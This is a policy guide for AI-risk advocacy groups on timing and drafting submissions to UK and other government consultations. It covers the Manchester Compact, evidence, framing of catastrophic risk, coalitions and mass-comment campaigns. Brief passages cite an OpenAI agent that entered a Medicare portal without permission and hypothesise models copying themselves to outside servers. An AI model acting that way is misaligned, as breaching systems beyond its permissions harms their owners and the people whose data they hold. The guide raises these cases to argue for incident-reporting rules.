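In autumn 2026, a House of Commons committee opened a long-term inquiry after whistleblower testimony and resignations at AI companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee heard from former and current staff of AI companies on 13 October and agreed a report on AI safety four weeks later, on 10 November. A group that began its research after the hearing would probably have been too late to influence that report.

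Incidents tend to draw attention to the most immediate problem. After a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions department in November, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He thought AI tools had enabled the attack, but neither measure deals with loss of control over AI. An AI-risk group can use such an incident to argue for wider safeguards, but it has to show how they are connected, or officials may reasonably conclude that better passwords and software updates are enough.

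A new leader can reopen policy questions even without an incident. Burnham had been in office about four months when he spoke to the MPs. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair on 23 September that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter made no commitments, but it showed groups that ministers had not yet ruled out new rules.

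To respond within days, a group needs most of the material in advance. A reusable evidence file could hold:

- a page on each of its three or four main requests, with suggested wording and replies to the best objections
- key facts with their original source, the date and the next date to check them
- a log of AI incidents, separating what investigators have confirmed from what the press has reported
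- a calendar of inquiries, bills, elections and holidays
- the names of people who can approve a text or speak to officials at short notice

Keeping the file current also takes time, and a large file soon becomes unreliable. The file saves time when the group can adapt an existing text instead of writing a new one.

### Britain in December 2026

Britain has several AI policies at different stages, so a group there has to decide what to submit now and what to hold back. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a forum of major economies. Andy Burnham said in September that he would use the role to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and set out four principles: people should be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong; developers should be open about risks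 and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

A British AI law, if there is one, will come after that. Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter. The summit is in November 2027, but Burnham accepted that governments might need safeguards before then.

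The Compact is still being drafted, so a submission can affect its scope. In the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham called his statement "the start of a new conversation" and said it had come from talks with AI companies, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to call OpenAI's. As with the EPA's rules, the companies concerned spoke to the decision-maker before there was a text. The Prime Minister's Office did not invite written views from the public in its announcement, so for now a group would have to send its ideas unasked or go through Parliament.

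Parliament is a good place to start. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Burnham that the four principles echoed the committee's recent report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Burnham's principles clearly cover incident reporting and independent checks, but they do not mention liability for harm, protection for whistleblowers or controls on the models that companies use internally before release.

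The last omission matters most for Burnham's own argument. He warned about AI systems that could build their successors with little or no human involvement, and companies would do this work internally, possibly long before they released anything. A two-page note could point this out and suggest a sentence for the Compact that extends independent checks to internal use. It could also cite the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham, since officials can't easily dismiss their own institute as alarmist. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

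Other governments' positions limit what a group can usefully request. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that, according to a White House official, the US would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs support from both the US and China. A proposal for a global AI regulator therefore has little chance in the G20 next year. The US would more easily accept a shared definition of a serious AI incident or common methods for testing models.

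Such requests can also build on existing work. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) already describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". An international network of government AI institutes has completed its first guidance on testing. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members met civil society organisations as well as companies in Seoul in July. Groups with technical staff may therefore be able to contribute through the network.

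The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) dates the summit to 14 and 15 December. Any comment period could easily run over Christmas, so a group that wants to respond should find a reviewer now.

| Policy | Position on 5 December 2026 | What to do |
|---|---|---|
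| Manchester Compact | Four principles, no full text | Send a short note with one or two additions now |
| Commons report on AI safety | Government reply due around 18 January 2027 | Tell officials now which recommendations to accept, and why |
| Long-term Commons inquiry | Opened in October | Check the terms and deadline, then send evidence on a gap |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government plans an amendment | Give MPs or peers a narrow amendment now |
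| International AI standards | Due before 14 December | Wait for the text, then comment quickly |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December | Wait, then look for openings in how officials apply it |
| AI bill | No timetable | Keep detailed drafting in the evidence file |

A general call for an AI bill would be badly timed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for one in September, along with a single AI regulator. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing regulators. A small group repeating the request two weeks later is unlikely to get a different answer. It would do better to try to influence the government's reply to the Commons report, which ministers have yet to give. There it can press for one recommendation, such as mandatory incident reporting, without having to win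 the argument for a whole bill.

Even this plan needs checking every few weeks. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that in October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes internal disagreements and very tight deadlines around the Compact. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) warns that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically. A group might spend a few days on short notes this month and save most of its hours for the first full draft of the Compact, or for an AI bill if another incident brings one forward. UN meetings on AI follow a separate calendar and need their own preparation.

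## Writing a submission officials can use

Officials running a consultation usually have to condense many submissions into a summary for others, which can leave out the arguments. *A missed opportunity for public health* traces this through three versions of an EU impact assessment (a document that compares policy options) for rules on marketing unhealthy products to children. The officials cited consultation input 26 times in the first draft and 13 times in the final version, mainly to record which groups held which position. The first draft included public health organisations' argument that the existing rules and industry codes of conduct did not work, but the second left it out. The final version noted only briefly that the public health community supported stronger rules on alcohol and that many broadcasters, advertisers and food companies disagreed.

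A group can word its submission so that the request is hard to separate from the main reason for it, though it can't control how officials summarise the submission.

### Reading the terms and choosing questions

The work starts with reading the consultation's terms of reference, which set out what officials want to know and what they have ruled out, and noting the page limit, format and deadline. RAi's *Advice on Consultations*, which a publicly funded British research programme on responsible AI wrote for its own researchers, warns that parliamentary inquiries often allow only a week. Before drafting, it helps to write one sentence naming the decision the group hopes to influence and the person or body that will make it, because a group that can't do this probably has nothing useful to send.

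A group doesn't have to answer every question, as RAi reminds its researchers. It should pick the few on which it knows something that other respondents don't, such as the result of a test it has run or how a similar rule worked in another country. Popular questions are often a poor choice. In the rulemakings that Spangher and colleagues used to test AI-written comments, commenters made an average of 7.8 claims about each provision, but the median was two. A careful comment on a dull definition may therefore be one of the few that officials read on it, while a comment on the headline proposal is one of dozens.

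Officials' documents can show where they need help. Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology* that US chemicals regulators often have to decide with incomplete data and frequently acknowledge the uncertainty in their final decisions. Meyer and colleagues suggest that scientists look for research questions in those acknowledgements. An AI-risk group can similarly search a department's earlier papers for terms that officials left undefined or effects they could not estimate.

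### Stating the request and proposing wording

The main request belongs in the first paragraph. RAi tells its researchers to begin with the most important things they think the government should do, and to give explanations and references later. Many researchers do the reverse, because academic papers build up to their conclusions. An official who stops after half a page should still know who ought to do what, and why. A sentence of the form "X should do Y because Z" is also the most likely to be included in a summary along with its reason.

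The group should then propose exact wording. If there is a draft, it should quote the clause and give the replacement text. DOCKET's uptake figures show that agencies sometimes borrow commenters' words when they rewrite a provision. Drafting also exposes gaps in the group's thinking. People who agree that "powerful models" need testing may find, when they try to define the term, that they had different models in mind. A request for information has no clause to amend, but the group can still offer a definition or a paragraph for the eventual report.

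How much the group asks for affects its chances. For *When Will They Listen*, Shapiro examined 708 issues that commenters had raised about 12 US rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies agreed with them at these rates:

| Type of comment | Agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Request to clarify the text | 54% |
| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
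| Legal argument | 14% |

The gap between clarifications and substantive changes is clear but only 16 percentage points. Agencies turned down 65% of the requests for stricter rules and 59% of the requests for looser ones, which Shapiro does not treat as a real difference. Agencies agreed no more often when several commenters raised the same issue. Legal arguments received the longest answers and the least agreement, as one would expect if agencies write those answers in case a judge reviews them.

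Clarifications surely succeed partly because the agency gives up little by granting them. Shapiro suggests that officials may look for concessions that leave the core of a rule intact. But a clarification can matter a great deal. If a draft requires companies to report incidents involving "deployed" models, for example, a group could ask officials to confirm that this includes models that only the company's own staff use. If they agree, the rule covers internal use without a fight over a new obligation.

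If a group asks whether a vague word covers something, officials may answer no and put the exclusion in writing, when a regulator or court might have read the word more generously. The group should therefore propose the answer it wants and give a reason for it. It can also request a clarification as a fallback in case officials reject its main request.

### Supplying evidence

Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. These former officials all came from one agency and were describing their own preferences, which may differ from what changed their decisions. The EPA also deals with measurable emissions and doses, whereas much of the debate about severe AI risk concerns systems that don't exist yet. The survey is still a better guide to what officials want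 than campaigners' guesses.

Small groups can supply data too. They can count incidents in public records, estimate how many staff hours a reporting duty would take, or compare how five jurisdictions define a frontier model. Officials may need all of these but have no time to produce them.

Evidence also has to be in a form officials can use. Meyer and colleagues report that the systematic reviews behind chemicals policy often keep only about 5% of the papers reviewers first find, because the rest fail criteria that academics often don't know about. AI policy has no comparable standard, but officials will have similar trouble using a test result if a submission omits the model, test date and method.

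The best data on what commenters currently supply come from Tran and colleagues, who studied 2,664 comments from federal AI consultations after removing short and duplicate ones. They used a language model to extract the citations. In a check against comments labelled by hand, about 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those present. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length and allowing for organisations that had commented more than once.

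| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

In a comment of typical length, a business would cite about four sources and a civil society organisation about nine. Civil society organisations cited more of every kind of source, from twice as many government documents to more than three times as many research articles.

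Preprints, papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research articles, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet, and some of the others may have been too recent to have done so. An AI-risk group therefore needn't avoid preprints, but it should label them and check whether a reviewed version has come out.

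More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of all such citations, and 13 of those 38 commenters were civil society organisations. Groups naturally cite their own research, since it is often why they have something to say, but officials may give it less weight if nothing independent supports it. A list of papers from five AI-risk groups that share a funder has much the same weakness, though the study would not have counted those as self-citations.

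These figures don't measure whether the evidence influenced regulators, but they give some reason to doubt that more references would help. Civil society organisations already cite more than twice as many sources as businesses, yet several studies of other US rules found that businesses had more influence. A group with nine references would probably gain more from making sure that two of them answer the exact question than from adding a tenth.

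### Answering the objection and saying who is writing

If a proposal would cost companies money, they will tell officials. The group should address the best objection itself, in terms that an opponent would accept as fair. That objection will probably be economic. Spangher and colleagues found that, on average, 63% of the claims in industry comments were mainly about economic costs and benefits, compared with 10% for advocacy groups and 7% for individuals. Because the people who ask for protection rarely discuss what it would cost, officials may have only industry's figures to go on. Even a rough estimate from the group would give officials something to compare with those figures.

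Trade associations are more likely than individual businesses to object on legal grounds. In the AI dockets that Tran and colleagues studied, they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that individual businesses did. If it is unclear whether a regulator has the power to do what a submission asks, the submission should name that power, because an official can't do much with a good idea that the agency has no authority to carry out.

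Finally, the group should say who it is, what it works on and who pays for it. Researchers who study industry lobbying want governments to insist on such openness. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation* recommends that governments make references mandatory, so that officials can check the facts, and highlight industry-funded research. It also warns that busy officials may miss some of the tactics in industry submissions.

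Openness also protects the respondent. *Are Cyclic Volatile Methylsiloxanes POPs?*, by scientists who took part in an EU consultation on chemicals, urges independent experts to respond because people with a stake in the outcome can otherwise dominate. The scientists add that others had accused them of conflicts of interest that they did not have. An AI-risk group can expect the same, particularly if it has ties to effective altruism, and a plain statement leaves less to insinuate. Two or three sentences are enough:

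> We are a charity that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A private foundation, named below, pays for most of our work. We take no money from AI developers.

The last sentence has to be true. If a major donor owns shares in a company the rule would affect, or a co-author used to work there, the group should say so instead.

### A vague request, redrafted

Many submissions contain a sentence like this one:

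> The government must make sure that companies develop advanced AI safely.

An official can agree with everything in a submission and still not know what to do. To make it useful, the group writing it has to decide who must act, in which cases, by when and why.

Australia offers a realistic setting. Its new AI safety regulator is meant to penalise companies that fail to report incidents "rapidly", and somebody will have to decide what that means. A group could propose this clause:

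> The developer of an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must notify the AI safety regulator within 72 hours of learning that the model has entered a computer system without the system owner's permission. This duty applies whether the model was publicly released, used internally or being tested.

The numbers are only illustrative. Each part of the clause settles something that the original sentence left open:

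| Part | Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | The developer | Hospitals and shops that use the model don't have to investigate it |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, and entry without permission | Small developers and minor faults are exempt |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the developer learns of it | A company can't wait for its own full investigation |
| Scope | Release, internal use and testing | A company can't avoid the duty by calling the model unreleased |

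The reason comes straight after the clause. The government learned of the OpenAI agent's breach of its Medicare portal only in September, three months after it happened. Earlier notice would have let the portal's owner look for the weakness sooner and warn anyone affected.

Before sending this, the group should check whether the case supports the clause. The 72 hours start when the developer learns of the breach, so the deadline would have saved months if OpenAI knew in June. If OpenAI did not find out until September, the deadline would have changed nothing, and the group should ask for a duty to monitor what agents do.

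Companies will object that they rarely understand an incident within three days. The group can respond by splitting the duty into a short notice of what happened and which system was affected, due within 72 hours, and a full report due within 30 days. A technical reader may reasonably object that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a smaller model could break into a portal too. The group could let the regulator revise the threshold every year, or base the duty on company size instead. If an existing law has a suitable threshold, the group can avoid an argument by using it.

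The submission can end by asking for a clarification as a fallback. If the government prefers to keep "rapidly", it should at least confirm that "incidents" include those that occur during internal testing.

### Drafting with AI

A language model can turn a few notes into a well-organised submission within a minute. Spangher and colleagues tested how closely model-written comments resemble what people write. They gave five models the proposals from 558 rulemakings, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with the real comments.

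The models imitated the form of human comments much better than the content. Depending on the model, 65% to 82% of the stylistic features and types of argument in the AI comments also appeared in human comments on the same rule, but only 18% to 30% of the claims matched a claim that a human had made. Most of the other claims made a point that no human had made about a topic that humans had raised.

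The AI comments were also more cautious and more general. About 86% of GPT-5 mini's claims recommended modifying the proposal, compared with 44% of human claims, and the AI comments rarely opposed a proposal outright. Procedural arguments made up 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims but only 16% of human ones, and arguments from experience were almost absent from the AI comments. The AI comments also covered nearly all of the provisions, while people concentrated on a few.

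A claim that no human made could be a good point that everyone else had missed, and the test did not measure whether officials would have found the AI comments useful. The models tested ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 and included two versions of Llama 3. They are well behind the best ones now available, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

The comparison between ways of prompting may be more reliable. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of stakeholder raised the share of matching claims by at most 2.2 percentage points. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other comments raised that share from 18% to 25%. So the models lacked information more than instructions, and a group can provide information by stating what it has tested or seen and which clause it wants.

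It makes sense to write the request, the facts and the proposed wording first, then use a model to shorten the text, find ambiguities and suggest counterarguments. People should check that the edited version still makes the request they intended, since most of the models' answers agreed more with government and industry than with labour unions, and 18% of the time their answers supported both sides of the same point. People should also open every reference, because models can invent them. In 2023 a US judge penalised lawyers for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Officials can easily overlook a fluent text with nothing specific in it, especially where they use software to sort submissions.

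### How openly to name catastrophic risk

AI-risk groups often support a rule to reduce catastrophic risk, but the same rule may have other benefits. Incident reporting, for example, also helps patients whose records an AI agent has exposed. A group has to decide which reason to put first in its submission.

| Framing | Where it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Inquiries into AI governance, policy on frontier models | Officials set it aside as speculative or out of scope |
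| Security | Cyber security, defence, export controls | Government restricts foreign rivals and leaves domestic developers alone |
| Consumer protection | Product safety, liability | Government offers refunds and labels |
| Present harms | Human rights, discrimination, public services | Rules fit current systems and fail for later ones |

One reason to argue from present harms is that officials can act on them. A consumer affairs department has powers over products and guarantees but can't do much with an argument about human extinction. Evidence of present harm is also easier to check. Some people in effective altruism add that policymakers and many other AI policy organisations regard existential risk as a fringe concern. They argue that a group gets a hearing by working on problems that policymakers and these organisations already recognise, and that human rights are a particularly good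 starting point because governments have long accepted them as a norm.

Research on another movement gives this view some support. In *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, Judge-Lord (2022) studied campaigners who asked US agencies to consider how pollution and its costs fall on different communities. He compared 13,179 draft rules with their final versions and found that agencies more often changed a rule to address such concerns when groups had raised them. The results also support the theory that an agency's institutions affect how receptive it is to a framing. If this applies to AI, a group should look for a framing the agency already has a process to handle, such as security review or product recalls.

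However, agencies can adopt a movement's language without doing what it wants. According to *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, agencies rarely address environmental justice in ways that activists find acceptable. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings, frontline community groups were among the organisations least likely to succeed on substance. AI-risk groups could similarly find that a policy mentions safety repeatedly but places no new obligations on developers.

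The case for naming catastrophic risk openly is partly practical, because the reason for a rule shapes its details. If officials think incident reporting is about stolen data, they may reasonably exempt cases where a model copies itself to an outside server without touching anyone's records. A group worried about loss of control would consider those the most important incidents to report, but if it argued only from present harms, it could win a rule that doesn't cover them.

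Candour about motive matters too. Most AI-risk groups publish their views, so an official can easily find out why a group that campaigns about extinction has made a submission on consumer guarantees. If the submission doesn't mention that motive, the official may wonder what else the group left out, and may become suspicious of other AI-risk groups as well. Concealing the motive would also be a kind of deception, even if nobody noticed, because officials are supposed to weigh the reasons people actually have.

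Being open about concerns over superintelligence is less risky than it used to be, at least in Britain. The Lords played down the subject in 2018, but a respondent who raises it now can quote the prime minister. The same point would be less persuasive in a country whose leaders regard safety rules mainly as an obstacle to growth.

Nobody seems to have tested these framings against each other in AI consultations, so this is a matter of judgement. A reasonable default is to name the catastrophic concern briefly in the statement about who is writing, and argue mainly from issues the department has the power to address. The group should use only arguments it believes. If any detail of the rule depends on the catastrophic concern, such as covering internal testing, the group should spell out that detail and give the real reason for it. In an inquiry into AI governance in general or frontier models,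 catastrophic risk can be the main argument, because officials have asked about it.

### Two submissions compared

Two AI-risk groups framed their submissions differently, and both had good reasons. In its evidence to the House of Commons inquiry into AI governance, CLTR named extreme risks openly. Good Ancestors built its submission to the Australian Treasury's autumn 2024 review of how consumer law applies to AI around products and liability.

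| | CLTR | Good Ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Committee of MPs | Treasury officials |
| Subject | Governance of AI in general | Consumer law |
| Main argument | Britain can lead in managing extreme risks | Developers should bear the risks of their systems |
| Recommendations | Three | Eight |
| Most concrete proposal | Expert bodies that can spot gaps in regulation | An AI safety institute with defined functions |

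CLTR could be direct because the committee had asked a broad question. Its three recommendations are short enough for an MP to remember, and a committee that writes its own recommendations could adopt them with little editing. But in the second one, CLTR asks the government to consider that it may need more anticipatory regulation for extreme risks, which a minister can satisfy by replying that the government has considered it.

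Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* puts the same worry in the department's own terms. Australian businesses that deploy AI often can't examine or control the models they buy, so a law that holds only those businesses responsible gives developers little reason to make the models safer. This is a standard product liability argument that someone who has never thought about AI risk can follow. The group also stated its larger concern. It wrote that an AI accident could do far more harm than typical consumer goods, compared the safety it wanted with that of aviation, and told officials to plan for the systems of the coming years.

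Some of the submission's eight recommendations fit the consultation less well. One was to create an AI safety institute, which was unlikely to come out of a review of consumer law, although the government later announced one. Two others concern global safety norms and could have been combined. An official with room for one sentence on the submission would have had to choose which of the eight to mention.

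The consumer law submission is the better model of the two for most consultations, because it gives officials a reason to act within their own powers. But its central idea still needs to be drafted as a clause. Good Ancestors could have proposed, for example, that a developer be jointly liable with the business that supplied its model for any harm the business could not reasonably have prevented. Treasury lawyers might well have disliked the wording, but they would have had to explain their objections to it.

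## Submitting alone, in a coalition or as a mass campaign

Once a group knows what it wants to ask for, it has to decide whether to send the text under its own name, find other organisations to sign it, help supporters write their own submissions, or give thousands of people the same letter to send.

| Form | What an official can infer | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert submission | Somebody knows the subject and can answer questions | Research and drafting time | Officials take it for one group's opinion |
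| Joint submission | Several organisations agree on this text | Negotiation and approvals | Signatories remove everything they dispute, and little remains |
| Many distinct submissions | People care enough to write, and may know things officials don't | Workshops, and hours of each supporter's time | Supporters repeat one another or make mistakes |
| Mass-comment campaign | The organiser can mobilise people | One letter and a large mailing list | Officials read the letter once |

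### What mass-comment campaigns achieve

In a mass-comment campaign, one group organises many identical or nearly identical submissions. Judge-Lord (2021), in *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?*, used plagiarism-detection methods to trace thousands of them in US rulemaking between 2005 and 2020. 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of all public comments, and most of these organisations lobbied in the same public interest coalitions. Business campaigns that posed as grassroots movements were rare, and almost all of them responded to a large public interest campaign.

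*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information. Scholars have tended to compare form letters with expert comments and judge the letters inferior, but Judge-Lord thinks this is the wrong comparison, because the letters work like signatures on a petition in support of an expert comment from the same coalition. When the EPA proposed a rule on which waters federal law protects, for example, an environmental organisation sent a 69-page technical comment for itself and several allies, and their coalition of 15 organisations mobilised about 944,000 comments in support.

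His chapter *Policy Influence* tests whether such support helps by scoring how far each coalition got what it wanted, from −2 to +2. In the main comparison, of 228 coalitions and lone organisations, public interest coalitions with a campaign scored about one point lower than those without. This doesn't mean the letters did harm. Public interest groups often campaign when they expect to lose, since a campaign also brings in supporters and donors, and the poor results came largely from the first Trump administration. The waters coalition scored +1, but so did three environmental groups that commented on an air pollution policy without any campaign. The best predictor of success was supporting the agency's proposal, which was associated with a score about 1.5 points higher.

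Campaigns might also work indirectly, through members of Congress. Legislators commented more on rules that drew many letters, although controversy over a rule could explain both. Judge-Lord writes in his summary that coalitions did better when they mobilised more legislators, and in the *Conclusion* to the same work he considers this the most likely route to influence. His regression gives this little support. Each additional legislator on a coalition's side was associated with a rise of 0.008 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Legislators also sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

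The sample may be too small to detect a modest effect, and officials who expect a campaign may allow for it when they write the draft, which this method would miss. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, by contrast, found that agencies responded more often to concerns that campaigners had raised. A campaign may therefore do more to get a subject mentioned than to win a particular demand.

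Most campaign letters don't make a specific demand. In Brookings' *More than spam?*, the political scientist Rachel Potter examined 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014, 57 of which were targeted by campaigns. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, but only 25% of theirs referred to a specific aspect of the rule, compared with 45% of industry's. The rest mostly expressed values, such as a love of clean air, which are little help to an official rewriting a clause.

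Potter could not measure the campaigns' influence on policy, but she describes how an EPA official used them in 2011 to defend a clean air rule before a Republican-led House committee. The official cited more than 800,000 comments in favour of the rule, about two thirds of them from campaigns. If a government proposes an AI safety rule and expects opposition, AI-risk groups could help it defend the rule in the same way. Mass comments are less useful when the official disagrees with them. The US consumer finance regulator has told campaigners that a rough count of opinions may show public interest in a topic, but that the law requires it to decide on the facts and the legal merits.

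### Who joins a coalition

The evidence for coalitions is more encouraging, though it depends on their members. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 US rules. She removed routine text such as headings and footnotes, then used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that each comment shared with the final rule. Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had significantly more influence by this measure. Coalitions that crossed party lines, included businesses or had more money did not.

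In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Dwidar suggested two reasons. Different kinds of organisations bring different information, and busy officials may treat agreement between unlikely partners as a sign that a proposal is sound. Several experts gave Animal Ask similar advice about unexpected supporters. For example, farmers' signatures could help a submission on animal welfare.

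Shared phrases can mislead because commenters often quote the draft. Dwidar removed such quotations by hand from about 225 comments and got nearly the same scores. This check doesn't rule out that diverse coalitions form more easily around ideas the agency already likes.

She also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. A mass campaign draws attention to a rule, so adding one to a promising coalition could make the coalition's work harder.

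Finding different kinds of signatory is a better strategy than collecting more signatures. In Judge-Lord's main comparison, doubling the number of organisations in a coalition was associated with a gain of only about 0.2 points. When he compared the same organisations across several rules, coalition size no longer predicted success. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar's later study of groups that represent disadvantaged people, found that working in a coalition was not enough by itself, but that diverse membership and financial capacity predicted influence. The result on money differs from her earlier one, so it is unclear how far diverse membership can make up for a lack of funds.

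This counts against a joint letter from five AI-risk groups with the same concerns and perhaps the same funder. Such a letter does save officials from reading one argument five times. A hospital association or a cyber security company would add knowledge the five groups don't have, but persuading either to join might take weeks.

### 11,395 responses on animal transport

The British consultation on live animal transport drew campaign letters, a petition, personalised replies and expert submissions. According to Defra's *Improvements to animal welfare in transport* (2021), the environment department's account of the results, officials counted them as follows:

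| What officials received | How they counted it |
|---|---|
| Identical replies from RSPCA supporters | 7,445 responses, with one summary |
| Identical replies from supporters of Animal Aid, an animal rights group | 184 responses, with one summary |
| Petition from Compassion in World Farming with 111,295 signatures | One summary, and no addition to the total |
| All other replies, including personalised ones that the National Farmers' Union had encouraged | 3,766 responses, assessed individually |

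The petition had almost ten times as many names as the consultation had responses, but officials did not add them to the total. Other British officials have kept campaign responses separate too. For the *Draft Animal Welfare (Sentencing and Recognition of Sentience) Bill 2017*, they reported 9,084 responses and, separately, 64,169 from the campaign organisation 38 Degrees.

In the transport case, the RSPCA letters did count towards the percentages. Without them, the share of respondents who thought export journeys for slaughter and fattening unnecessary would have been roughly 58% instead of 87%. The decisions, however, did not follow the percentages:

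| Proposal | Response | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban exports for slaughter and fattening | 87% thought such journeys unnecessary | Confirmed |
| Count exports as "for fattening" only if slaughter follows within six months | 85% against | Time limit removed, which widened the ban |
| Exempt poultry from the ban | 78% against the exemption | Exemption kept |
| Stop sea journeys in winds of force 6 or above | 67% in favour | Dropped |

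Defra kept the poultry exemption partly because the RSPCA letters "did not highlight specific welfare concerns with poultry exports". In its own expert submission, the RSPCA had even accepted that breeders need to export chicks. Thousands of people had therefore sent a simpler demand than the RSPCA's own, and officials could compare the two. On sea journeys, Defra said it lacked the evidence for a rule based on wind strength and left the decision to ships' captains.

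Ministers had reason to confirm the export ban without the RSPCA letters, because ending excessively long journeys for slaughter and fattening was already a manifesto commitment. The campaign more plausibly influenced the removal of the six-month limit, since it asked for a ban on exports for fattening however long the animals lived after arrival, and the government agreed. But Defra said it removed the limit because respondents thought nobody could enforce it, and many people outside the campaign had made that point.

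Defra changed several of its proposed journey limits in response to detailed evidence. Poultry businesses reported that 99.5% of newly hatched chicks survived journeys of more than 24 hours, and Defra raised its proposed limit from 21 hours to 24. Welfare groups had evidence that chicks suffer as their yolk reserves run out. Defra proposed that exporters making longer journeys should at least have to keep a journey log and give the birds a special nourishing gel. Defra also raised the limit for newly weaned pigs to 12 hours, partly so that workers could vaccinate them during unloading. Defra says the original proposal was eight hours, whereas Animal Ask says it was six.

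The pig industry was satisfied with much of this. Driver (2021) told National Pig Association members in *Defra confirms future policy for the welfare of pigs at transport* that the government had listened to the association's concerns. Most of these changes loosened the rules, and Defra needed the industry's cooperation to make them work, so a welfare group with equally good evidence might have had less success.

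A longer campaign letter can answer more of a consultation's questions, but it may put supporters off. Animal Aid's letter covered 20 of the 30 questions, while the RSPCA's covered five. In *Defra publishes their response to 'live export' consultation*, Animal Aid thanked its 184 supporters for taking part in something "far more challenging" than earlier consultations. The RSPCA is a much bigger charity, so comparing the two campaigns doesn't tell us how many people the longer letter put off.

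Parliament passed the export ban in May 2024, in a different bill from the one Defra had named. The Scottish Government says the governments involved have continued to discuss wider transport reforms.

### Workshops, an open letter and volunteer teams

AI-risk groups have mostly mobilised people on a much smaller scale. For Australia's 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI, Good Ancestors sent its own submission and ran workshops, in person and online, for members of the public worried about AI. The workshops explained the consultation process, supplied evidence from international research and helped participants write submissions expressing their own beliefs. Sherburn and Dyer wrote in one event listing that the organisers would assume participants knew the risks and would focus on what the government could do about them. The listing shows two attendees, though others may have come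 without registering.

A few submissions can matter in a consultation of that size. Counts of the submissions from individuals range from about 100 to 160, out of 510 in total, so ten workshop participants would have made up 6% to 10% of the individuals. Good Ancestors does not report how many submissions the workshops produced, and there is no sign that officials noticed them as a group. If the participants had all relied on the same evidence pack, officials might have read the later submissions much faster than the first.

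Good Ancestors also advised Australians for AI Safety, whose open letter to the responsible minister, Ed Husic, opened with the economic argument that Australia would only realise the potential of advanced AI if the systems were ethical. The letter also listed practical steps for the government. Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, spoke for the signatories on national radio, and *The Guardian* mentioned the campaign. An open letter can attract press attention that a consultation response rarely gets, but it can't go into much detail, so Good Ancestors was right to send its own submission as well.

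The PauseAI member who wanted to answer the call for evidence on AI growth labs proposed instead that a small team of volunteers share the work of a single response. A team can divide the research and check its own drafts, which suits people with jobs and little specialist knowledge. But officials may see the response only as campaigning against AI development, especially if it strays from the questions to argue for a general halt.

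Volunteers could instead write separately about what they know from their own work. A nurse could describe what happens when a hospital's AI system fails, and a software engineer could explain which safeguards an AI agent can bypass. The replies from the farmers' union's members received individual attention because the members had changed the text substantially. An organiser who wants the same should give supporters the facts, the deadline and questions to answer, and let them write the answers in their own words.

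### Working with groups that put present harms first

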